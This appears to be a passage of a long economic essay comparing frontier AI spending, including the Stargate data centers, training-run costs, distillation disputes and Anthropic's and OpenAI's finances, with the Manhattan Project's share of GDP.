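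Developers' own figures are much lower. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, gives $16 billion for the Michigan site. Lockwood reports a $15 billion investment in the Wisconsin site, and Data Center Frontier describes Shackelford as a $25 billion development. Each figure is a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for the same site, probably because it leaves out the chips, which Oracle buys separately. But the figures are still 35 to 50 percent higher than what Epoch AI allows for construction alone. This may be partly because Epoch AI's cost breakdown assumes that a data center takes electricity from the grid, while Shackelford will have its own gas plant. In November 2026 Texas approved 620 engines for the plant, with a total capacity of 2.6 gigawatts (Thomas 2026, in the Cleanview newsletter).

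Abilene accounts for most of what the partners have spent so far. At the five other large sites, construction without chips would cost about $71 billion at Epoch AI's prices. If builders had finished 10 to 40 percent of that work by late 2026, a guess based on the progress in the table, that work had cost $7 billion to $28 billion. Adding Abilene gives a total of $38 billion to $59 billion, or 8 to 12 percent of the $500 billion, with nearly half of the four years gone. That total is also well short of the $100 billion the partners said they would begin deploying at once. Deposits on chips for the unfinished sites would raise the estimate.

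This spending averaged 0.06 to 0.09 percent of GDP over 2025 and 2026. Most of it fell in 2026, when the share was about 0.1 to 0.15 percent. The estimate that AI investment inside the United States is about 1 percent of GDP this year already includes all of this spending.

Epoch AI expects the five unfinished large sites to be complete in late 2028. Meeting that date would require about $100 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 at Epoch's prices, or 0.3 percent of GDP, and about 0.4 percent at Bernstein's. Stargate could therefore match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for two years without spending the full $500 billion.

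That schedule could easily slip. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Lordstown has banned future data centers. The incoming governor of Texas, where three of the seven sites are, said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until new rules were in place. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI is considering revising its expectations for 2027 after the November elections.

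### Converting other announcements

OpenAI and its partners have announced many other large sums, several of which overlap with Stargate. E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites* describes an agreement between Oracle and OpenAI to spend more than $300 billion over five years, or $60 billion a year, which is just under 0.2 percent of GDP. The agreement covers sites in Shackelford, in New Mexico and in the Midwest, so adding it to the $500 billion would count the same data centers twice. Adding the $100 billion that Nvidia pledged in September 2025 to invest in OpenAI would also double-count, since OpenAI would use the money to help pay for data centers.

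In July 2026 OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia. Li reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元！OpenAI豪掷超300亿美元建数据中心，推出Presence平台进军企业软件市场* ("Cloud Spending Target Soars to $750 Billion") that the total investment is more than $30 billion and that construction will continue until 2032. Over six years that is about $5 billion a year, or less than 0.02 percent of GDP. But $30 billion is only about $9 billion per gigawatt, far too little to include the chips. A fully equipped site would cost closer to $96 billion at Epoch AI's prices, and its yearly share of GDP would be about three times as high.

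Some announcements cannot be converted into yearly costs without more information. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Equipping all of it would cost about $300 billion, bringing the total with the seven existing sites to more than $500 billion. The yearly share would depend on how long construction takes, and none of the $300 billion counts as spent, because a lease is a commitment.

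OpenAI has also raised its forecast of its own computing costs. It gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026). Much of this money is rent to Oracle and other chip owners, so adding it to the cost of the data centers would count some spending twice.

### One programme or many projects

Stargate has no single budget. Five developers are building the six large sites, Oracle and SoftBank own the chips, and outside investors supply much of the capital. For example, a joint venture including Crusoe and the asset manager Blue Owl raised $11.6 billion in debt and equity for Abilene's second phase in May 2025, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Projects abroad also use the Stargate name. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists a site in Abu Dhabi, which would not count towards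 the $500 billion for the United States.

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, argues that the bomb, unlike AI, rested on well-understood science. That is fair for the physics, but the Manhattan Project's factories were unproven, while Stargate's builders are buying equipment that already runs elsewhere.

Cancelling part of Stargate need not reduce American investment in AI, because the sites are privately owned and another company can still use them for data centers. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Microsoft wanted the site, whereas in 1944 nobody but the government had a use for a half-finished uranium plant.

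There is still a good case for treating Stargate as one programme. All seven sites will serve OpenAI, which can move its planned capacity from one to another, as it did with the Abilene expansion. According to Li, OpenAI is also taking over more of the planning and design. Stargate's many sites and contractors don't weaken the case, because the Manhattan Project also had many of both. By comparison, Colossus 2 has one owner but three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

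Whether to count Stargate as one programme depends on what the comparison is for. Its combined share of GDP is the right figure for estimating how much computing power a single AI developer could control. But that figure is misleading if the question is whether one organisation can pay for a Manhattan Project, because Groves had one source of money and OpenAI needs a new set of lenders and partners for almost every site.

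## What it costs to train one frontier model, or to catch up with one

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers produce each one in a training run, a single long computation whose size they measure in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about $90 million worth of hardware. The Manhattan Project's peak share of national output would equal $137 billion in 2026, about 1,500 times as much.

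The company behind the model has to spend far more than $90 million, because experiments and staff raise the cost of developing a model of this size to between $1 billion and $3 billion. The computing bills of the two leading independent developers, which also cover running models for customers, have reached $40 billion to $50 billion a year. For a small fraction of that, a company can match the models the leaders had a year or two earlier.

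### What "the cost of training" can mean

The published cost of a model may include only the final training run, the run and the experiments before it, or all of that plus staff. Some figures are instead the cost of the data center, which will be used for many other runs.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million, and that the machines cost $800 million to buy. The $40 million is an amortised cost, which includes electricity and the part of the machines' price that matches the share of their working life spent training GPT-4. OpenAI could use the machines for other work for years afterwards, so GPT-4 accounts for only a twentieth of their price.

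Before the final training run, developers generate artificial training data, train smaller models to test ideas, and sometimes train full models they never release. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run. Their evidence comes mainly from three models of the early 2020s and from Meta's computing facilities.

They also estimated staff costs for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, by counting the contributors named in each model's documentation. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. Much of the pay was in equity, and without it the staff portion falls to 19 to 33 percent. These figures depend on guesses about how much of their time contributors spent on each model, with a median guess of 20 percent for most of the models.

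### From FLOP to dollars

The hardware cost of a run follows from a short formula:

**Hardware cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × working life in seconds)**

FLOP per second per dollar is a chip's maximum speed divided by its price. Berg and Ho use 2.2×10^10 for Nvidia's H100, which many developers used for their 2024 and 2025 models. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum speed that a training run achieves. A typical assumption is 40 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. A working life of four years is 1.26×10^8 seconds.

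Multiplying the three gives about 1.1×10^18 FLOP for each dollar of hardware. Dividing 10^26 by that gives $90 million.

The estimate of about $90 million counts only part of the price of the chips. An H100 can perform 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second, so Berg and Ho's figure implies a price of about $45,000 per chip, which probably includes part of the server around it. At 40 percent utilisation, the run takes 70 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Those chips cost $1.3 billion to buy. The run uses 7 percent of the four years over which that price is spread, which again gives about $90 million.

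Utilisation is one of two assumptions that matter a lot. Halving it to 20 percent doubles the cost to $180 million. A rate that low is realistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training on a slightly weaker chip, and even less for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

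The other is how quickly the chips lose value. The formula spreads the price evenly over four years, or 25 percent a year. Cottier and colleagues instead assume that a chip loses value as better ones appear, about 32 percent in a year of use. The same run on new H100s would cost about $116 million by their method.

Berg and Ho assume that chip performance per dollar, measured in FLOP per second, improves 1.3-fold a year. Their H100 figure dates from July 2025, so by December 2026 the best chips should deliver about 1.45 times as much performance per dollar, which lowers the cost to $62 million. This estimate extrapolates a trend and doesn't use the price of a particular chip.

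Using numbers with fewer digits can reduce the cost further. The H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If developers can do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic without harming the model, the cost on current chips falls to about $31 million. Two runs of 10^26 FLOP can therefore differ twofold in cost, depending on which kind of arithmetic the developers used.

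### Adding buildings, experiments and staff

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large data center. The rest pays for things like buildings, networks and electricity. If the $90 million covers only servers, the full cost of the run is about $150 million.

As a check, 70 million chip-hours would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, a typical rental price for an H100. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use, they would cost $105 million to $211 million.

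The cost of experiments is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on all research and development computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released. OpenAI's figures came from reports on its 2024 finances. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published theirs when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

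A $150 million run would therefore be part of a research computing budget of $660 million to $1.56 billion. Cottier and colleagues' multiple of 1.2 to 4 would put that budget at only $180 million to $600 million. Most of the difference probably arises because Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work that went into one model, while a company's whole budget includes basic research and work on later models. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so they take a larger share of spending than of FLOP.

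Epoch AI gives staff budgets for three companies. MiniMax spent about 34 cents on staff for every dollar of research computing. Anthropic spent 71 cents per dollar on staff and other expenses in 2025, according to press reports.

| What the cost covers | Low, millions of dollars | High, millions of dollars | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware used by the final run | 90 | 90 | Formula above, H100 chips |
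| Final run with buildings, networks and electricity | 150 | 150 | Servers are 60% of the cost |
| All research and development computing | 660 | 1,560 | Final run is 9.6% to 22.6% of the total |
| The same, plus staff | 890 | 2,670 | 34 to 71 cents per dollar of computing |

Even the highest figure is 2 percent of the $137 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak year. That figure is also on the high side, because it includes the company's whole research effort in the cost of the models it released.

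The full purchase price of the data center is a closer match to the Army's accounts than the share of that price assigned to one training run. The 29,000 chips and their servers would draw about 37 megawatts. At Epoch AI's standard price, a data center of that size costs $1.4 billion, or 0.004 percent of American output, which is a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

### Why a small run may need a very large company

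The formula does not account for how long training takes. Two thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in four years, and the hardware cost would still be $90 million, but the model would be obsolete by then. Finishing in 100 days takes almost fifteen times as many chips, and the cost stays at $90 million only if someone uses the chips for the rest of their working lives. Frontier developers use them for further research and to serve customers.

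A company can rent chips instead of buying them, and MiniMax uses only rented computers for its research. But a renter still has to pay for experiments without knowing in advance which will succeed. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to final training runs for released models.

GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Renting the chips would have cost about $390 million, based on the middle of those ranges and of the usual rental prices. Buying them would have cost about $2.8 billion.

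*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the full cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run about every day and a half.

Some of the money pays for running Claude for customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving its models. If research and training still take 60 percent of computing spending, they now cost about $24 billion a year, and ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would account for only 6 percent of that. Either final training runs are a smaller part of research spending than they were at OpenAI in 2024, or Anthropic is also doing a few much larger runs.

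OpenAI's budget is similar in size. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.15 percent of American output, more than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

### The old trend in training costs

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They used 41 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it was released. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high for individual models but grew at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year.

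Their data ended in 2023. They extended the trend from GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train, and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations could afford to train such models.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, roughly fits that trend. The formula gives a hardware cost of about $240 million, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, compared with the trend's $215 million for that date. The ranges are wide, so the close match is partly luck.

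OpenAI used to increase training computation about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, as Epoch AI notes, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's recent models also used less computation than many people had assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on social media that many of them took far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves").

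The hardware cost of 10^26 FLOP was $62 million to $90 million, so most of these models cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion in hardware that the trend predicted. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the trend described the largest models, while Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute.

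Nesov guesses that training Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, and he expects the model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 to take about 1.5×10^27. On current chips those runs would cost roughly $190 million and $930 million. If he is right about the second run, the prediction of a billion-dollar run will come true only slightly late. He infers his numbers from prices and published performance curves, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

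Developers clearly get more capability from each FLOP than they used to. GPT-4.5 took about 2.6×10^26 FLOP if its chips ran at 40 percent utilisation, while most of the far more capable Claude models of 2026 stayed under a limit less than half that. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This fits with a company spending $40 billion a year while its final training runs stay small, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need chips.

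### The falling price of a given score

The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

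The 13-fold yearly fall is in the cost of running a finished model, and the cost of training may not have fallen at the same rate. Smaller models are cheaper both to run and to train, but a developer can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in running costs. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing, which in proportional terms implies a 1.5-fold yearly fall for computing. The remaining factor of eight or nine must come from better software, smaller models and companies accepting lower profits.

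Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different method and found a much slower fall. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price roughly halved each year, falling by 0.73 log points. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market, including those of models that few careful buyers would choose. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of tests, because leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the index by 0.49 log points a year.

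Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for), which cancelled out the lower price per token. Customers can therefore pay far less for answers as good as last year's, but may not save money if they keep buying the newest model for harder work.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

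The best-known example of catching up cheaply is V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The report states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out staff costs, and because it uses a notional rent, it does not show what the hardware cost. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months. At the H100 price of $45,000 each, the chips would have cost $92 million, more than sixteen times the published figure.

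If final runs made up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's research computing for V3 cost $25 million to $58 million. A later paper put the cost of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, at $294,000, but that covered only the additional training on top of V3.

Much of the surprise in early 2025 came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run with American companies' entire budgets. The comparable figure for GPT-4 is its amortised cost of $40 million, or about twice that at cloud rental prices. DeepSeek's run was still much cheaper, which was an achievement.

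The FLOP counts help separate the reasons. By a common rule, training takes six operations per token for each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Berg and Ho estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much, yet V3, released 21 months later, beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

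This implies that the computation needed for GPT-4's level of performance fell almost threefold a year. Two models are weak evidence for a rate, and some of V3's advantage may have come from learning from other companies' models. Still, Nesov estimates that new methods at the leading companies reduced the computation needed for a given result about threefold in 2026.

If each year the computation needed to repeat a run fell threefold and chips became 1.3-fold cheaper, the cost of repeating the run would fall almost fourfold a year. A final run that costs a leader $150 million would then cost a follower about $40 million after one year and about $10 million after two, provided that the follower knew the better methods.

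### The dispute over distillation

A follower can also learn from a leader's model through distillation, which means collecting the stronger model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of running a campaign that extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. By Anthropic's count, that was more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had extracted. American developers see such campaigns as taking the results of expensive research and breaking their terms of use. Others argue that learning from other models' outputs is a standard technique, and that followers also do much research of their own.

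Answers from a leading model are very cheap compared with the research behind them. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges would cost about $390,000. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined. The leaders' complaint is therefore partly justified, because the price of the answers covers the cost of producing them but hardly any of the research.

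Those exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A follower still needs the other data and enough chips to build a capable model before the exchanges are much use. The exchanges help most in later training, where a few good examples of reasoning or coding can replace many failed experiments.

Nobody has shown how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. A company that can skip experiments should devote a larger share of its research computing to final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent, compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent, fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent hardly does. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent without its video model, Hailuo, although that calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them.

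The evidence from models' behaviour is weak too. Andon Labs found in tests that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because the model could have learned to do so from Claude's outputs posted online.

Distillation may also make the low figures for the leaders' own models misleading. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained one of its mid-sized Claude models partly on the outputs of a larger one. If so, the mid-sized model's own FLOP count understates the compute needed to create it, because it leaves out the larger model's training run.

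### How far behind the followers are

The lag behind the frontier is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. The strongest open-weight models need much larger machines and are closer to the frontier. In late 2026 the best were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models.

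Following at this distance costs far less than leading. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, which were 3 and 4 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The saving came mostly from smaller and fewer runs. If the shares attributed to final runs are accurate, MiniMax spent about $4.40 on research computing for each dollar of final training, and OpenAI spent $10.40. Knowing what works may therefore save a follower more than half of its research computing per dollar of final training. The follower still has to obtain the chips, much as the Soviet Union still had to build factories after its spies had supplied the American design.

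Getting enough chips for one run is not a serious obstacle for a large Chinese company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's in Memphis. Based on Colossus 2's electrical power, that equals at least 50,000 H100s. Horinger could therefore complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months if its chips reached the same utilisation. But it could not also run a frontier developer's experiments and serve that developer's customers during those months.

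The LessWrong user backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a secret project would need fewer chips than the proposals assumed. Nesov replies that how bad the news is depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. By his estimate, matching Fable 5.0 would take 10^26 FLOP even with the methods of 2026. A secret project of that size would still have to hide a 37-megawatt data center, or a somewhat smaller one with newer chips.

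### Why cheap followers have not reduced the leaders' spending

A follower reaches a given level of performance after the price of that performance has dropped. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest, by 66 percent a quarter, when a model first reaches a given score. After six months the price is down by almost nine-tenths. A company that reaches the same score then may have spent little on training, but it can't charge much for its model.

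The leaders also sell cheaper versions of their earlier models. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear because they have to compete with frontier developers that are lowering their own prices. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *The finances of AI*. Weaker models are one possible reason, and another is that the Chinese companies sell in a different market.

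Lower computing prices have so far led customers to buy so much more that total spending has risen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

As a result, the time gap between leaders and followers can stay the same while the spending gap grows. If the cost of repeating a given training run falls fourfold in a year, a follower can afford to train last year's frontier model on a modest budget. But over the same year, Anthropic's spending on computing rises fourfold and OpenAI's threefold, and a developer that wants to be first has to keep up with those budgets. If OpenAI's spending tripled once more, it would reach $150 billion in 2027, a larger share of national output than the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

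## Whether companies can keep paying for the frontier

Budgets that triple every year must eventually outgrow private finance, and some people conclude that only governments will then be able to build the most capable models. The argument has three premises:

1. The cost of staying at the frontier will keep rising.
2. That cost will pass what private investors can supply.
3. Beyond that point, only states can pay.

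The first premise holds for the developers' whole budgets but is doubtful for a single training run. The second could come true, though more likely because investors lose confidence than because they run out of money. The third is wrong about most states. Spending $120 billion a year, about 0.4 percent of American GDP, would strain every government except those of the United States and China. Four American companies each plan to invest more than that in 2026. A state-scale actor is a government or company that can keep up such spending for several years, and probably more companies than countries can do so.

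### How soon one run could cost 0.4 percent of GDP

If the cost of a training run grows by the same factor every year, a short formula gives the time it takes to reach a threshold:

**Years = ln(threshold ÷ present cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a training run costs $500 million today and the cost grows 2.5-fold a year. The threshold of 0.4 percent of GDP, $122 billion, is 244 times today's cost. The cost would reach it in ln 244 ÷ ln 2.5 = 5.50 ÷ 0.92 = 6.0 years, around the end of 2032.

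| Present cost of one run | Growing 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 17.5 years | 10.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| $500 million | 13.6 years | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| $1 billion | 11.8 years | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting cost. If costs grow 2.5-fold a year, doubling the starting cost brings the date forward by only nine months, while slowing growth to 1.5-fold a year delays it by more than seven years. GDP growth also raises the threshold. If GDP rises 5 percent a year, the central estimate becomes 6.3 years and the slow-growth estimate becomes 15.4 years.

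The starting cost and the growth rate are both uncertain. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost about $150 million or less to train, including buildings and electricity. The run it has postponed until January 2027 would cost about $1.5 billion if Vladimir Nesov's guess about its size is right. The 2.5-fold growth rate describes models released up to 2023. From GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to the postponed run, hardware costs would have roughly doubled each year. Starting at $1.5 billion and doubling every year also gives a little over six years, so six years is a reasonable estimate if the trend continues at all.

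Whether companies can keep paying depends heavily on whether the cost includes more than the final training run. At the three companies whose accounts are known, total research computing cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as the final runs. Total computing costs, which include serving customers, are higher still.

| What reaches $122 billion a year | Present level | Yearly growth | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
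| One final training run | $0.5 billion | 2.5-fold | 6.0 |
| The research computing around such a run | $2.2–5.2 billion | 2.5-fold | 3.4–4.4 |
| OpenAI's whole computing bill | $50 billion | 3-fold | 0.8 |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates current trends to estimate that the data centers used to train the leading models of 2030 would have a purchase price of about $200 billion. The forecast describes this as close to 1 percent of American GDP, though it is nearer 0.65 percent. Spread over two years of construction, the spending would be $100 billion a year, a little below the threshold. The forecast puts the amortised cost of developing one of those models at only billions of dollars.

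### What could break the trend

Epoch AI considers three kinds of disruption most credible. Investors or regulators could turn against further growth, chips or electricity could run short, or the way developers produce AI could change, for example if AI automated much of the research.

A shortage of chips would limit the size of single training runs even if money were unlimited. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. The computation used in the largest runs was growing 4 to 5-fold a year, while installed capacity was growing only 2.3-fold. At those rates, if runs did not get longer, a single run would need every AI chip in the world in five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. No developer could get all the chips, and a run that could use only a quarter of them would reach that limit in three to four years. The growth of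 single runs must therefore slow before or around the time their cost reaches 0.4 percent of GDP, unless chip production speeds up.

Better algorithms may already have slowed the growth in the cost of a single training run, as the smaller runs behind GPT-5 and most of the 2026 Claude models suggest. But developers' yearly budgets, which investors have to fund, have kept growing. The premise of rising costs is therefore much better supported for yearly budgets than for single runs.

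### Cotra's limit of 1 percent

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

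One percent of American GDP is now about $327 billion. On Cotra's assumptions, the cost of the largest training run would reach the one percent limit in the early 2040s. If the cost started at $500 million and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit around 2034.

Her projected cost was too high for 2025, when GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. For the end of 2026 she projects about $1.4 billion, which is close to the estimate for Anthropic's postponed run. That agreement depends on Nesov's guess, and two data points are weak evidence of the rate of growth.

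A training run has a single total cost, so the one percent limit is better compared with the Manhattan Project's total cost than with its spending in the peak year. The total was 0.96 percent of American output in 1945, which makes one percent a fair estimate of what a government once paid for an urgent project. The limit does look too high when compared with the project's peak-year share of 0.42 percent.

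Cotra's limit is a poor estimate of what a company would pay for one run. AI investment in the United States has already reached about 1 percent of GDP, but many companies share it and much of the equipment serves customers. If research computing still cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as final runs, it would cost 4 to 10 percent of GDP for a company whose final run reached Cotra's limit. A company could approach the limit only by putting a far larger share of its research budget into one run than developers do now.

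### Anthropic's contracts and the cash behind them

Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 share offering give unusually good evidence on whether a frontier developer can cover its costs from revenue. In the third quarter the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Customers were therefore covering nearly all of its costs, including research, while it was spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year, or 0.12 percent of American GDP.

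The larger payments are still to come. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the schedule.

| When the payments fall due | Billions of dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about 378 | about 116 |
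| 2031 to 2045 | about 448 | about 30 |

The middle row assumes that the $447.5 billion due through 2030 includes the first year's payments. On that assumption, one company founded in 2021 has signed contracts to pay about $116 billion a year from late 2027. Allowing for economic growth by then, this would be about 0.3 percent of American GDP, compared with 0.42 percent for the Manhattan Project in 1944.

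About $214 billion of the $895 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under agreements that fix no dollar amount. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven of the largest deals, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them even if it never uses the capacity.

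Anthropic should have no difficulty paying for the first year. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) also puts the amount due at $70 billion, and annualized third-quarter revenue is already $68 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that Anthropic then raised $81 billion in the share offering. (Other reports say more than $100 billion, perhaps because they include shares sold beyond the base offering.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the offering Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

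From late 2027 the company needs its revenue to grow. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, spending $116 billion a year on computing requires about $240 billion of annual revenue, three and a half times the present rate. Williams (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

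Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. At that pace it would reach $240 billion a year by the summer of 2027, but if growth slowed to 10 percent a quarter, it would take until about the beginning of 2030.

If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic could keep paying until around the end of 2030. Its other costs, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, are about $18 billion a year. Its reserves would fall by about $20 billion in the first year and $66 billion a year after that. This calculation is generous, since it leaves out the agreements with no fixed amount and counts an unused credit line as money. Still, it suggests that a failure would take several years of disappointing sales.

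### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI is in a weaker position, although its plans are about as large. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay.

Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below target. That figure includes projected customer use of OpenAI's products. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, which is the fairer comparison with Anthropic's $68 billion.

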